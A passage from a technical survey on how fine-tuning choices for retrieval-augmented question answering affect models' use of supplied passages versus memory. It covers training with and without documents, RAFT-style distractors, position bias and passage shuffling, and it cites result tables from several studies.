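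The models' scores before fine-tuning help explain why those trained with relevant documents were less accurate when tested without them. Qwen3-0.6B scored 23.4% before fine-tuning, 32.3% after training without documents and 23.2% after training with relevant ones. Training with relevant documents barely changed its accuracy, while training without them improved it. For the 14B model, the corresponding scores were 63.5%, 64.1% and 58.4%, so training with relevant documents reduced its ability to answer from memory.

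Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained three of the smaller models with relevant documents, updating only the attention weights in some runs and only the *feed-forward* layers in others. Feed-forward layers process each token separately, and researchers often link them to stored facts. Compared with feed-forward training, attention training raised accuracy with supporting documents by 2.2 to 9.0 points and lowered it with misleading ones by 5.9 to 12.0 points. This is better evidence of a cause than the attention measurements alone, because the researchers controlled which weights could change.

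### Longer contexts in pretraining

The same trade-off may arise before fine-tuning. Uzunoglu and colleagues hypothesise that training puts less pressure on a model to store information in its weights when the context already contains plenty of it. They call this the *Information Abundance Paradox*.

Part of the argument is mathematical. Let $I_k(\rho)$ be the least information about a task that the weights must hold for the model to keep its average loss at or below $\rho$ with a context of $k$ tokens. For a longer context of $m$ tokens,

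$$I_m(\rho) \leq I_k(\rho)$$

In the proof, any model that achieves the loss with $k$ tokens ignores the extra text in the longer context, so it makes the same predictions with the same stored information. A longer context can therefore never increase the minimum information the weights need to hold, but the proof doesn't show that training will find a solution that stores less.

To test the hypothesis, the researchers pretrained models of 20 million to 750 million parameters with context windows of 512 to 32,000 tokens. Closed-book accuracy rose as the window grew to about 2,000 tokens, then declined. In a control with the two smallest models, the researchers filled long windows with unrelated chunks of text. The models' ability to predict text barely changed with window length, which suggests that the related text mattered more than the length. The control did not measure closed-book accuracy,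 and all of these models are far smaller than the ones people use.

More context in training does not always make a model depend on it. In experiments with artificial tasks, longer training contexts made models more dependent on worked examples for operations on binary and letter strings, but had little effect for digit-by-digit arithmetic or a simple cipher. *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (2026) found that pretraining can develop the ability to use both stored knowledge and knowledge from the context if the data combine repetition within documents, some inconsistency and an uneven distribution of facts.

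In *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025), when the test prompt contradicted a model's memory, the model became more likely to answer from memory as the prompt grew longer. A model trained on long contexts may therefore rely heavily on supplied text in general but still miss the relevant sentence in a long prompt.

### Mixing the examples or separating the models

Many applications need a model to answer from a document when there is one and from memory otherwise. Lee and colleagues first tried training one model on examples with and without documents. They kept the total number of examples fixed and attached documents to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them. Raising the share with documents generally improved results when the model was given a document and slightly worsened them when it wasn't. An even mix gave the best balance.

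They then kept two models, one trained with documents and one without, and used the first for prompts that contained a passage and the second for those that did not. This routing averaged 56.7 across nine datasets and both settings, compared with 55.6 for a single mixed model. With LoRA, which needs two small sets of added weights instead of two full models, routing averaged 54.5 and the mixed model 53.0.

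In the LoRA results, the model trained only with documents averaged 52.9, which is 1.6 points below routing. Routing uses that same model whenever there is a passage, so the gap must come from questions without one. If the two settings count equally, the model trained with documents was about 3 points less accurate on those questions. This estimate is rough, because the same method puts that model's advantage with passages at 8.6 points, while the detailed results for the nine datasets put it at 2.7.

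Routing performs only slightly better than the mixed model, and it has an advantage in training data. If the mixed model had the same total number of examples as each separate model, it saw only half as many of each kind. Wang and colleagues use a special token to mark the examples that depend on the prompt, which lets one model learn both behaviours and takes fewer resources than routing.

The routing rule checks only whether a passage is present. In retrieval-augmented generation, the search component usually returns something, so most questions would go to the model trained with documents, even when the passages are useless or false. Lee and colleagues assumed that the context was reliable and relevant. They left NQ Conflict out of the routing test because a model can't reliably produce its counterfactual answers without the passage. In a separate test with up to 20 retrieved passages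 per question, the advantage of training with documents shrank as the number of passages grew. The researchers suspect that a model trained to rely on its context is more easily misled by irrelevant passages.

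## Adding distracting passages to training examples

A model fine-tuned only with useful documents gets no practice at ignoring useless ones. Developers can provide that practice by adding distracting passages to the training examples. *RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) set out an early recipe for this, called Retrieval Augmented Fine Tuning, which raised scores on several benchmarks. But a model trained this way might also learn to ignore true passages that contradict what it learned earlier, and RAFT's tests could not detect this.

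### The RAFT recipe

Each training example has a question $q$, several passages and a target answer $A^*$. A share $P$ of the examples contain the golden passage $D^*$ along with distractors $D_1, \dots, D_k$. The rest contain only distractors:

$$\text{share } P:\quad q + D^* + D_1 + \dots + D_k \;\to\; A^*$$

$$\text{share } 1-P:\quad q + D_1 + \dots + D_k \;\to\; A^*$$

The target answer is the same whether or not the golden passages are included. For example, one question asks for the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. Two golden passages connect the family to the Oberoi Group and place the group's head office in Delhi, while a distractor describes a Ritz-Carlton hotel in Jakarta. If the golden passages are missing, the model must still answer "Delhi".

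In the earlier blend of reading and recall, suppose recall gives Delhi a probability of 0.2. With the golden passages in the prompt, reading gives it 0.9, and raising the weight on reading from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the loss from 0.60 to 0.19. With only distractors in the prompt, reading gives Delhi perhaps 0.01, and the same change raises the loss from 2.25 to 3.54. If the model had to use one weight for every example, the increase would lower the average loss only when $P$ was above about 76%.

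Training can also lower the loss on a distractor-only example by making the model remember that the answer is Delhi, as training without documents does. Zhang and colleagues intend this, and leave out the golden passage to make the model "memorize answers instead of deriving them from the context". They wanted a model for one fixed collection, such as a company's own documents, and tested it on the collection it had trained on. Memorised answers are useful there, at least until the documents change.

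The target also includes reasoning, written by GPT-4, that quotes the golden passage word for word. If followed literally, the recipe therefore trains the model to quote passages that are not in the prompt. This could encourage a model to invent citations, but the paper doesn't report how often that happened.

### What the benchmark gains measure

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with one golden passage and four distractors per question. They compared it with the untuned chat model and with a model fine-tuned on the same subject's questions and answers without passages. Besides HotpotQA, they used PubMedQA, which has yes-or-no questions about biomedical research, and three tests that ask for working calls to machine-learning software. The scores are percentages:

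| Test | Untuned, with passages | Tuned without passages, tested without | Tuned without passages, tested with | RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 58.8 | 59.7 | 71.6 | 73.3 |
| HotpotQA | 0.03 | 6.4 | 4.4 | 35.3 |
| HuggingFace | 26.4 | 61.1 | 42.6 | 74.0 |
| Torch Hub | 8.6 | 84.9 | 82.8 | 85.0 |
| TensorFlow Hub | 43.1 | 86.6 | 60.3 | 86.9 |

The 35-point gain over the untuned model on HotpotQA is weak evidence of better reading. The untuned model scored 0.03%, or three correct answers in 10,000, which is implausibly low for a chat model given the passages. Zhang and colleagues attribute the untuned model's poor scores to its answering style, which did not match the reference answers. A chat model might reply in a full sentence where the reference is just "Delhi", and a strict scorer would mark that wrong. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*,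 Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) report that the larger Llama-2-13B, with only a few worked examples in its prompt, reached an F1 of 53 on 2WikiMQA, a similar test of multi-step questions. The model, test and metric all differ, but the result suggests that Llama 2 models can handle such questions once they are shown the expected format.

The model tuned without passages is a fairer comparison because it had practised the answer style. RAFT beat it by 31 points on HotpotQA when both had passages at test time. That gap combines the effects of training with passages, distractors and written reasoning. Without the reasoning, RAFT scored 25.6%. On Torch Hub and TensorFlow Hub, RAFT did no better than the model that had no passages in training or testing, so memorised answers could account for RAFT's scores there.

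The table shows why distraction is a problem. The model trained without passages scored lower on four of the five tests when it was given passages, by as much as 26 points on TensorFlow Hub.

### Choosing the mix

Zhang and colleagues varied $P$, the share of training examples that include the golden passage, on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The best value was 40% for one dataset, 60% for another and 100% for the third, so distractor-only examples helped on two of the three. The paper recommends 80%, which was not the best value for any of them.

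At test time, the prompt always contained the golden passage and four distractors, so any benefit from training on distractor-only examples did not come from handling failed searches. The model may have read more carefully, or it may have memorised more of the collection and used its memory when it misread a passage. Either could produce the same benchmark score. Changing "Delhi" to another city in the golden passage would help separate these explanations, but RAFT included no such conflict test.

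A second experiment varied the number of distractors in training and gave the models the top three search results at test time. The best number of distractors was three for Natural Questions, two for TriviaQA and one for HotpotQA, while the main experiments used four. Models trained on golden passages alone often did worse than those trained with distractors. Training with distractors also made accuracy steadier when the number of passages changed at test time.

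Newer training data still includes distractor-only examples. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) introduces NoisyInstruct, which pairs each question and answer with a hint, distractors, both or neither. When an example has distractors but no hint, the model has to answer from its own knowledge or reasoning.

### Random and misleading distractors

A misleading search result and a random passage cause different errors. Yoran and colleagues examined questions from Natural Questions that Llama-2-13B answered correctly without a passage but incorrectly with one. The wrong answer appeared in the passage 77% of the time when the passage was a low-ranked search result, and 37% of the time when it was random. Asked who plays Jason on *General Hospital*, the model named the right actor without a passage, but it changed its answer when given a search result about an actor named Jason who is known for playing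 a character called Cooper.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, turn this difference into a number. They give a model a question $q$ and an irrelevant passage $p$, and tell it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

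A model might also answer from memory here, despite the instruction. Any such tendency should affect all passages for the same question similarly, so the researchers use the measure mainly to rank those passages.

They call a passage hard if its score is above 0.8 and weak if it is below 0.2. Placing a weak passage beside the golden passage for Natural Questions lowered the accuracy of seven models by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points. A hard passage lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points. Model size offered limited protection, since a hard passage still lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 81.1% to 75.2%.

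Better search can make the remaining irrelevant passages more distracting. Irrelevant passages that ranked higher were more distracting, and reordering the results with a second model made those near the top even more so. This makes sense, because an irrelevant passage has to resemble a relevant one to get past a good search system. Training on random passages therefore prepares a model poorly for the errors a good system is likely to make.

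Amiraz and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four kinds of distracting passage. One kind discusses a related topic, such as the birth date of Abraham Lincoln's son for a question about Lincoln himself. The other three mention a wrong answer and present it as hypothetical, false or uncertain. For a question about which film featured the song "On the Road Again", one passage described *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular misconception. Falcon-3-3B answered with that film, although the golden passage in the same prompt gave the correct answer, *Honeysuckle Rose*.

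### Training on relevant and irrelevant passages

A small amount of mixed training can make a model much less sensitive to random passages. Yoran and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B separately for three tests, using about 1,000 to 1,600 examples each. At each step of an example, the model saw the top search result, a low-ranked result or a random passage, with equal probability. For comparison, they trained other versions with no passages or only with top results. The table shows how each version scored when the test passage was the top result or a random one:

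| Trained with | Natural Questions: top | Random | 2WikiMQA: top | Random | StrategyQA: top | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 42.8 | 31.1 | 64.6 | 40.4 | 67.1 | 66.6 |
| Top results only | 46.3 | 31.4 | 66.7 | 37.5 | 69.0 | 66.9 |
| Mixed passages | 45.7 | 33.8 | 66.9 | 41.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

Compared with training on top results alone, mixed training raised scores by an average of 3.2 points when the passages were random and barely lowered them when the passages were good. The mixed models had learned to almost entirely ignore random passages. When given them, they scored within a point of the closed-book scores of the models trained without passages (34.1, 42.2 and 69.8).

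Filtering the passages is an alternative that needs no extra training. Yoran and colleagues used a small model to check whether a passage supported the generated answer, and used a closed-book answer if it did not. The filter protected the untuned Llama-2-13B from random passages, but it also discarded many useful ones. With the top retrieved passages on 2WikiMQA, it cut the score from 53.1 to 39.0.

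Amiraz and colleagues tested whether harder distractors make better training data. They took 800 questions from Natural Questions and gave each one five passages. One training set used the top five results after reordering. In the hard set, half of the examples had a golden passage and the four most distracting passages available, and the other half had five distracting passages. The hard set thus resembles RAFT with $P$ at 50%. Llama-3.1-8B gave these percentages of correct answers:

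| Test | No golden passage: untuned | Search results | Hard set | Golden passage: untuned | Search results | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 12.8 | 19.9 | 32.0 | 56.7 | 63.2 | 59.8 |
| PopQA | 8.7 | 18.0 | 21.6 | 61.3 | 75.1 | 71.2 |
| TriviaQA | 39.8 | 58.4 | 68.9 | 86.4 | 87.5 | 87.0 |
| WebQuestions | 19.0 | 30.4 | 36.8 | 53.8 | 59.6 | 59.7 |

The hard set helped most when no passage contained the answer. When the golden passage was present, the hard set did slightly worse than ordinary search results on three of the four tests. With the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, however, the hard set improved accuracy on three tests when the golden passage was present.

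Harder distractors may not explain all of the gain. The published scores imply that about 63% of the Natural Questions test examples had a golden passage. If each method of collecting passages supplied a third of the test, about 69% of the examples from ordinary search had one, compared with 50% of the hard examples. The training sets probably differed in the same way, so the hard set probably gave the model more practice at answering from memory, regardless of how hard its distractors were.

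### Relevance and surprise

Both RAFT and mixed training reward a model for using some passages and ignoring others. The model could learn to use a passage if it answers the question, or if its answer fits what the model remembers. In most training examples these rules give the same result, because the golden passage states the true answer and the distractors don't. They give opposite results when a passage reports a surprising fact, such as the move of Equatorial Guinea's capital.

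Training can separate the two rules when the golden passage corrects something the model has wrong, because only the relevance rule then produces the target answer. Examples the model cannot answer closed-book are therefore especially valuable, much as they are in Goyal and colleagues' account of instruction tuning. However, Yoran and colleagues dropped the single-step questions that a large GPT-3 model could not answer from memory, to avoid training their model to make up answers. Their model, Llama-2-13B, is much smaller and probably still got some of the remaining questions wrong, but the filter likely removed many useful corrections.

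Hard distractors may make a model worse at following its context. If a passage suggests a wrong answer, no golden passage is present and the target is the true answer, training rewards the model for preferring its memory to the text. This is close to training it to reject counterfactual contexts. The passages written by Claude contain warning signs, such as "may have" and "misconception", and a model might learn to notice those instead. Amiraz and colleagues did not run a conflict test that would show which it learned.

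Models do sometimes confuse surprise with irrelevance. Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *CUB*, a benchmark of methods for controlling how models use context, asked several models whether a passage was relevant to a question. The passages came from CounterFact, which has single-sentence statements of true or altered facts, and from Natural Questions. The table shows how often the models judged a passage relevant:

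| Model | CounterFact: true | CounterFact: altered | Natural Questions: true | Natural Questions: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 99.2% | 10.7% | 80.7% | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B Instruct | 99.6% | 19.6% | 94.7% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.5% | 82.1% | 95.2% | 83.1% |
| Command A | 100.0% | 99.9% | 94.3% | 91.8% |

The models often explained that an altered passage was irrelevant because its stated fact was wrong, even though every altered passage was on topic and the prompt told them to ignore their own knowledge. If a model like Qwen2.5-7B learns to ignore whatever it considers irrelevant, it could also ignore short corrections. The risk seems smaller with the longer passages from Natural Questions, which the Qwen models nearly always judged the same way with or without an altered answer.

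### Noise and conflict across 15 systems

Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024) report in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* that systems that cope better with noise are mostly worse at following a conflicting passage, as we would expect if resistance to noise came at the expense of context reliance. They suggest that a system that attends to everything in its context is easily distracted but also quick to accept new information.

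The evidence is more limited than this summary suggests. The abstract gives the number of systems as 15, but the main text names 14. The researchers could not test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with noise because the method needs access to the model's probabilities. The main results therefore compare noise and conflict for only nine systems. Six are small multiple-choice models such as BERT and RoBERTa, and three write free-form answers.

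For the multiple-choice models, the pattern holds on one dataset and reverses on the other. On SciQ, a set of science questions, DistilBERT correctly answered only 4.0% of noisy questions but followed 73.0% of conflicting passages. Longformer correctly answered 71.4% of noisy questions and followed 66.3% of conflicting passages. Across the six models, the rank correlation between the two scores is −0.71, as the theory predicts. On MedMCQA, a set of medical questions, it is +0.54. With only six models, neither correlation is distinguishable from chance.

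These calculations use only questions that each model had answered correctly without a passage. For MedMCQA, that was 23% to 32% of the questions, about the rate expected from guessing among four options. Many of the "conflicts" there may not have contradicted anything the model had learned, so SciQ is the better test. The free-form models answered even fewer questions correctly without a passage, at most 4.2%. On the questions they did not answer correctly, the model that handled noise best also followed altered passages most often, on both datasets.

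Shaier and colleagues report a drop of up to 96% when noise and conflict occur together. That figure comes from DistilBERT on SciQ, which fell from 97.4% to 1.0%. But noise alone had already reduced it to 4.0%, so the conflict added little. The noise also consisted of strings of words that a program had chosen to make the correct answer as unlikely as possible, so it did not resemble a retrieved passage.

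These models differ in architecture and pretraining, and the researchers did not vary the amount of noise in fine-tuning, so even a strong correlation across the models would not show what training on distractors does.

### Fine-tuning experiments that test both

Hagström and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mixture of relevant, irrelevant, conflicting and missing contexts, then tested them on three kinds of passage. With a golden or conflicting passage, a model scores a point for giving the passage's answer. With an irrelevant passage, it scores a point for repeating its closed-book answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The changes on Natural Questions were:

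| Qwen2.5 model | Golden | Conflicting | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B base | 44.0 → 66.1 | 41.1 → 61.9 | 22.4 → 18.5 |
| 7B base | 71.7 → 76.7 | 65.6 → 68.8 | 25.3 → 41.7 |
| 32B base | 77.3 → 79.2 | 66.7 → 69.2 | 39.7 → 46.3 |
| 1.5B Instruct | 70.1 → 51.0 | 62.8 → 45.6 | 28.2 → 42.2 |
| 7B Instruct | 76.2 → 59.6 | 65.0 → 52.7 | 31.0 → 48.1 |
| 32B Instruct | 81.4 → 71.6 | 59.9 → 64.9 | 43.8 → 42.0 |

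The two larger base models improved on all three kinds of passage, so a model can learn to ignore noise without becoming less likely to accept a surprising answer. The two smaller Instruct models showed the trade-off that critics of distractor training would expect: they kept their answers more often when the passage was irrelevant, but followed conflicting passages less. However, they lost even more accuracy on golden passages than on conflicting ones, so they seem to have become less likely to use any passage, rather than learning specifically to reject surprising facts.

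The form of the conflict matters here too. On CounterFact's single sentences, the same fine-tuning raised the 7B Instruct model's score on conflicting statements from 25.9 to 62.3. Hagström and colleagues warn that improvements on CounterFact may be inflated because the default prompt gave no instructions, and better prompt wording alone raised the model's score to 98.6. Some passages in the irrelevant category probably contained useful evidence, since for about 14% of those from Natural Questions, a majority of the models switched to the correct answer when given them.

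These results cannot isolate the effect of distractors, because the training mixture also included conflicting contexts. In *Towards Building a Robust Knowledge Intensive Question Answering Model*, Hong, Shao and colleagues (2024) left such contexts out. They fine-tuned Baichuan2-13B-Chat on reading questions after deleting about 40% of the text spans that held the answer and swapping some neighbouring words. Deleting the answer has much the same effect as leaving out RAFT's golden passage, since the training target stays the same.

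In a development test, accuracy on passages with the answer missing rose from 46.9% before training to 50.2% after ordinary reading training and 56.5% with the deletions and swaps. Accuracy on conflicts rose from 67.7% to 75.8% and then 79.1%. These conflicts were between two sources in the prompt, a text that gave the true answer and an accompanying list of facts that gave a false one. The researchers counted only the true answer as correct, so a model could improve by trusting the text more than the list or by using its memory to choose between them. Using memory would fail if the correct source contradicted what the model remembered.

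The exam-question experiments by Uzunoglu and colleagues better isolate the effect of irrelevant passages. Models trained only on irrelevant documents resisted misleading ones about as well as models trained on none, so the irrelevant documents seem to have taught them little resistance to text that contradicts their memory. Their resistance came from training without useful documents. RAFT trains both with and without useful documents, since most of its examples can include a golden passage while the rest contain only distractors. On this evidence, a developer who wants a model to accept surprising facts has more reason to worry about the distractor-only examples than about distractors placed beside a golden passage.

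## Shuffling the passages during training

A developer who places distractors beside a golden passage must also choose the order of the passages. Search systems rank their results, so training prompts often start with the best match. Shuffling the passages keeps a model from relying on that position and can make its accuracy depend less on where the golden passage appears. Its effect on how models handle knowledge conflicts is unknown.

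### Position bias

*Position bias* is a model's tendency to use the same passage more or less depending on its position in the prompt. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) measured this by moving the document containing the answer through a long list of other documents. Models tended to answer best when it came first or last and worst when it was in the middle, although Llama-2-7B did best only when it came last.

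Measurements from 2026 still show the bias, but its shape varies. *Make Position Uninformative* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on prompts with 30 documents. The model answered 67.3% of questions correctly when the answer document came first, 53.8% when it came fifteenth and 63.1% when it came last. *Lost at the End* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that read both images and text, and found that they favoured only the start. With ten passages, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 45.2% with the golden passage first, 32.3% with it fifth and 28.6% with it last. Removing the images did not shrink the gap. The gap was smaller in a 32-billion-parameter version, but still 10.5 points.

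*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes these patterns partly to two features of the architecture. Each token can draw only on earlier tokens, which tends to favour text near the start. The usual method of encoding positions weakens attention to distant tokens, which favours text near the end.

The order of the other passages matters too. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-RAG*, kept the golden passage first and found that rearranging the other four could change a model's answer from right to wrong.

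### What a fixed order teaches

Suppose every training prompt about Equatorial Guinea's capital has the AFP report first, a history of Malabo's harbour second and an article on Guinea-Bissau third. The rules "use the passage that answers the question" and "use the first passage" then give the same answers, so they have the same loss.

Ma and colleagues derive what an ideally trained model would learn. The probability it gives to slot $j$ holding the answer is

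$$r_j \propto \pi(j)\,\frac{F_1(x_j)}{F_{0,j}(x_j)}$$

Here $\pi(j)$ is how often the answer was in slot $j$ during training. The fraction compares how likely the text $x_j$ is as an answer passage with how likely it is as a distractor in that slot.

In an invented case, let the fraction be 4 for the golden passage and 1 for each of two distractors. If the golden passage came first in 90% of training prompts and in each other slot in 5%, the model gives it these probabilities:

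| Training order | Golden passage first at test | Golden passage third at test |
|---|---|---|
| Usually best first | 97% | 17% |
| Shuffled | 67% | 67% |

The model trained on the usual order does better when test prompts keep that order, so a benchmark with ranked passages could hide the problem. When the golden passage is in third place, this model gives 78% to the distractor in first place.

The distractors need to be shuffled along with the golden passage. If the distractors stay in rank order, the most convincing ones tend to come early. A promising passage in the first slot is then more likely to be a distractor, so the model learns to discount early passages.

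Ma and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Vicuna-7B on the same questions with different arrangements of 20 documents. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by the position of the answer document:

| Training | First | Middle | Last | Average over five positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8 | 52.3 | 63.5 | 56.6 |
| Distractors in rank order | 53.3 | 65.4 | 67.5 | 63.4 |
| Distractors shuffled | 62.2 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 64.6 |

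Both kinds of training improved results by about 13 points when the answer was in the middle of the prompt. Shuffling the distractors mattered mainly when the answer was at the start, where it prevented a loss of more than 9 points. In related runs, reversing the rank order shifted the advantage back towards the start, as the formula predicts. Training with answers only in the second half of the prompt produced the strongest bias towards the end.

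### Training for the same answer in any order

Several methods do more than shuffle the passages. An early example, *Never Lost in the Middle* (2023), trains models to answer questions in steps. *Position-Aware Parameter Efficient Fine-Tuning Approach for Reducing Positional Bias in LLMs* (2024) reorders the candidate passages and adds a small module that gives the model each passage's position.

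Ma and colleagues shuffle the passages and train the model on its own answers instead of the dataset's. They first give the original model only the answer document and record its response. They then train the model to produce that response when the document is hidden among 19 distractors. For Qwen2.5-7B with 20 documents, average accuracy rose from 61.5% to 70.9%, and accuracy at the worst position rose from 58.8% to 69.5%. Training on the dataset's short answers, with the same shuffled documents, gave 67.1% on average and 64.2% at the worst position, so the choice of target matters as well as the order.

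*Stable-RAG* instead looks for disagreements among a model's answers across all 120 orders of five passages. When the model is right in some orders and wrong in others, training rewards its most common right answer over its most common wrong one. Averaged over three datasets and two search systems, the share of responses containing the correct answer rose from 45.7% to 52.3% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 48.1% to 50.3% for Qwen3-8B. Some of this gain may not come from consistency across orders, because the training also teaches the model to give correct answers it had missed in every order, and to decline some questions when no passage contains the answer.

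### The order test in OpenDecoder

Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDecoder*, compared training orders directly. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Natural Questions and HotpotQA with ten passages per question, some of them deliberately weak or irrelevant. These are its F1 scores on five datasets:

| Training order | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMQA | Average |
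|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.42 | 52.57 | 20.13 | 20.26 | 22.07 | 30.09 |
| Reversed | 36.39 | 53.68 | 21.47 | 27.91 | 22.99 | 32.49 |
| Shuffled | 37.43 | 54.57 | 24.56 | 28.39 | 23.33 | 33.66 |
| Noise injected | 37.71 | 55.09 | 25.07 | 28.76 | 24.17 | 34.16 |

Shuffling the passages beat keeping their original order on every dataset, by an average of 3.6 points. Reversing them gained 2.4 points, even though a reversed order is just as predictable as the original. Mo and colleagues suggest that reversing helps by putting the best passages next to the question.

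Much of the apparent benefit of shuffling may come from avoiding the harm of training on weak passages in their original order. In a separate comparison, a version of the method without the training on weak passages averaged 33.2 on the same five datasets, only 0.5 points below the shuffled version, and the two scored the same on HotpotQA.

OpenDecoder also gives the model relevance scores for the passages and uses them to adjust its attention. These scores still indicate each passage's rank after shuffling, even though its position no longer does, so the test can't show how much shuffling helps a model that has only the text. The noise-injected row is harder to interpret, because the shuffled row's scores appear in the separate comparison as the result of training that already includes weak passages.

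### When the ranking is useful

A good search system's ranking contains real information, and a model that ignores it may lose accuracy. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *CORD*, studied this with Phi-3, a model with about 3 billion parameters, on MS MARCO, whose passages come ranked by a large commercial search system. The score measures how closely an answer's wording matches the reference:

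| Training | MS MARCO score |
|---|---|
| None | 41.34 |
| Given order only | 41.81 |
| Given order and reordered copies | 44.52 |
| Predictions forced to match a random order | 36.87 |
| CORD | 44.74 |

Adding reordered copies of the training examples helped, but training the model to make the same predictions for ranked and randomly ordered passages did harm. CORD also trains for matching predictions, but it can choose a milder reordering that leaves the top-ranked passages in place. A developer could likewise keep the ranked examples and add shuffled copies, at least when the search system is reliable.

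The drawback is that some position bias remains. When Ma and colleagues adapted CORD to Vicuna-7B, its average accuracy was 64.4%, close to the 65.3% of their own method. But when the answer document came first, CORD scored 52.9%, compared with 58.4% for their method.

### Passages that form a chain

Shuffling could cause a different problem when one passage is needed to make sense of another. In the Oberoi example, one passage connects the family to the Oberoi Group and another places the group's head office in Delhi. If the Delhi passage comes first, the model processes it before the passage showing that the group belongs to the family. The model can still combine the two facts when it answers, but this may be harder. A random order keeps a chain of $n$ passages in sequence with probability $1/n!$, which is one in two for two passages and one in 24 for four.

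Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, measured how passage position affects accuracy on questions that need two passages. They divided 18 documents into three sections of six. Accuracy depended on which sections held the two passages, but the distance between them within a section made little difference. On MuSiQue, Ministral-8B answered 29.7% of questions correctly when both passages were in the first section and 18.7% when both were in the middle. With one passage in each of these sections, it scored 21.5%, closer to the lower figure. The researchers call this the *Weakest Link Effect*.

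Some of this effect would arise because answering requires both passages. If the model found each one independently, the expected score with one passage in each section would be the geometric mean, $\sqrt{29.7 \times 18.7}$, or about 23.6%. The measured score was about 2 points lower, so the weaker position seems to have some extra influence.

When Zhang, Meng and Collier told models which documents contained the evidence, accuracy on MuSiQue rose by 4.8 to 11.5 points for passages in the last section of the input. This suggests that models often fail because they don't find a passage, rather than because they can't combine two. Training models to use passages in the positions they tend to miss should therefore help them answer questions that require a chain of passages. But this is an inference, since the study didn't train any models. Its tests also varied the position of the passages but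 not which step of the chain came first.

The training studies give mixed evidence. *CORD* and *Stable-RAG* both report gains on HotpotQA. Ma and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B with shuffled passages on questions whose answer was in a single document. Its score on MuSiQue questions then fell by 4.8 points in one collection of long-text tests and rose by 0.9 in another. None of these studies compares results when the supporting passages are in sequence with results when they are not. A developer concerned about the problem could randomise the positions of the supporting passages but keep their relative order.

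### Changing the attention mechanism instead

Shuffled training makes a model less sensitive to passage order, but it does not guarantee the same answer for every order. Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose PINE, a method that does guarantee this and needs no training. It lets each passage draw on all the others, including later ones. While processing a passage, the model treats it as the last in the list and arranges the others by importance, with the most important closest. It calculates importance from attention scores that contain no position information, so the order in the prompt has no effect. If passage 1 attends more to passage 2 than to passage 3, the model processes passage 1 as though the order were 3, 2, 1.

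PINE removes the worst positions but does not make the model much better at reading. With PINE, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 1.2 points above its average in ordinary use with 10 documents and 2.0 points below it with 20. With 20 documents, the unoptimised PINE code also took about eight times as long as ordinary use. Ma and colleagues' shuffled training raised Qwen2.5-32B's average accuracy by 4.5 points without adding a comparable delay. However, it can leave a position bias. After this training, Vicuna-7B still scored 58.4% when the answer document came first and 73.9% when it came last.

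These results come from different models, so they don't establish which approach is better. Ma and colleagues made a closer comparison by applying their training to a modified attention layout, different from PINE, that puts every document at the same distance from the question. The modified layout scored 51.2% and the standard layout scored 55.2%. The test had only 50 questions, and the uncertainty range for the modified layout ran from 11.6 points worse than the standard layout to 3.6 points better.

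PINE might suit chains of passages better, because it lets the model use a later passage when processing an earlier one. It improved two Qwen1.5 models by 12.6% and 5.3% on maths problems whose conditions appear in different orders. Wang, Zhang and colleagues did not test it on chains of retrieved passages.

### Shuffling and knowledge conflicts

No published study appears to have trained models on shuffled passages and then tested them on knowledge conflicts. The studies above measure ordinary accuracy, which doesn't show whether a model read an answer in the passages or remembered it. Ma and colleagues tested Vicuna-7B closed-book (without passages) on 50 questions. It answered 24% correctly after training, compared with 22% or 30% before, depending on the prompt. Shuffled training seems to have added few facts to the model's memory, but this result doesn't show whether the model would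 follow the passages or its memory when they conflict.

If the model selects passages only by relevance, shuffling should help it find a surprising passage anywhere in the prompt. If it also favours passages that agree with its memory, shuffling could make it more likely to reject corrections.

The three-passage example shows how large this second effect could be. Suppose the golden passage's fraction falls from 4 to 0.5 because it contradicts the model's memory. When that passage comes first, a model trained with the best passage usually first still gives it a probability of 82% because of its position, while a model trained on shuffled passages gives it only 20%. For the same reason, the second model would be less likely to rely on a false passage at the top of the search results.

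These numbers are invented, but researchers could test the prediction by fine-tuning two copies of a model on the same examples, one with ranked passages and one with shuffled passages. They would then put a counterfactual passage in each position and record counterfactual and parametric accuracy. If the model uses agreement with memory to recognise golden passages, the shuffled copy should give the remembered answer more often than the ranked copy when the counterfactual passage comes first.

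## Training models to reason step by step before answering

A developer can get written reasoning from a model by asking for it in the prompt or by fine-tuning the model on responses that include it. Only fine-tuning changes the weights, but much of the evidence on how reasoning interacts with memory comes from prompting. Training on reasoning often raises accuracy. Its effect on how much the model relies on the context depends on whether the model uses the reasoning to quote the passage or to recall facts from memory.

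### Quoting the passage before answering

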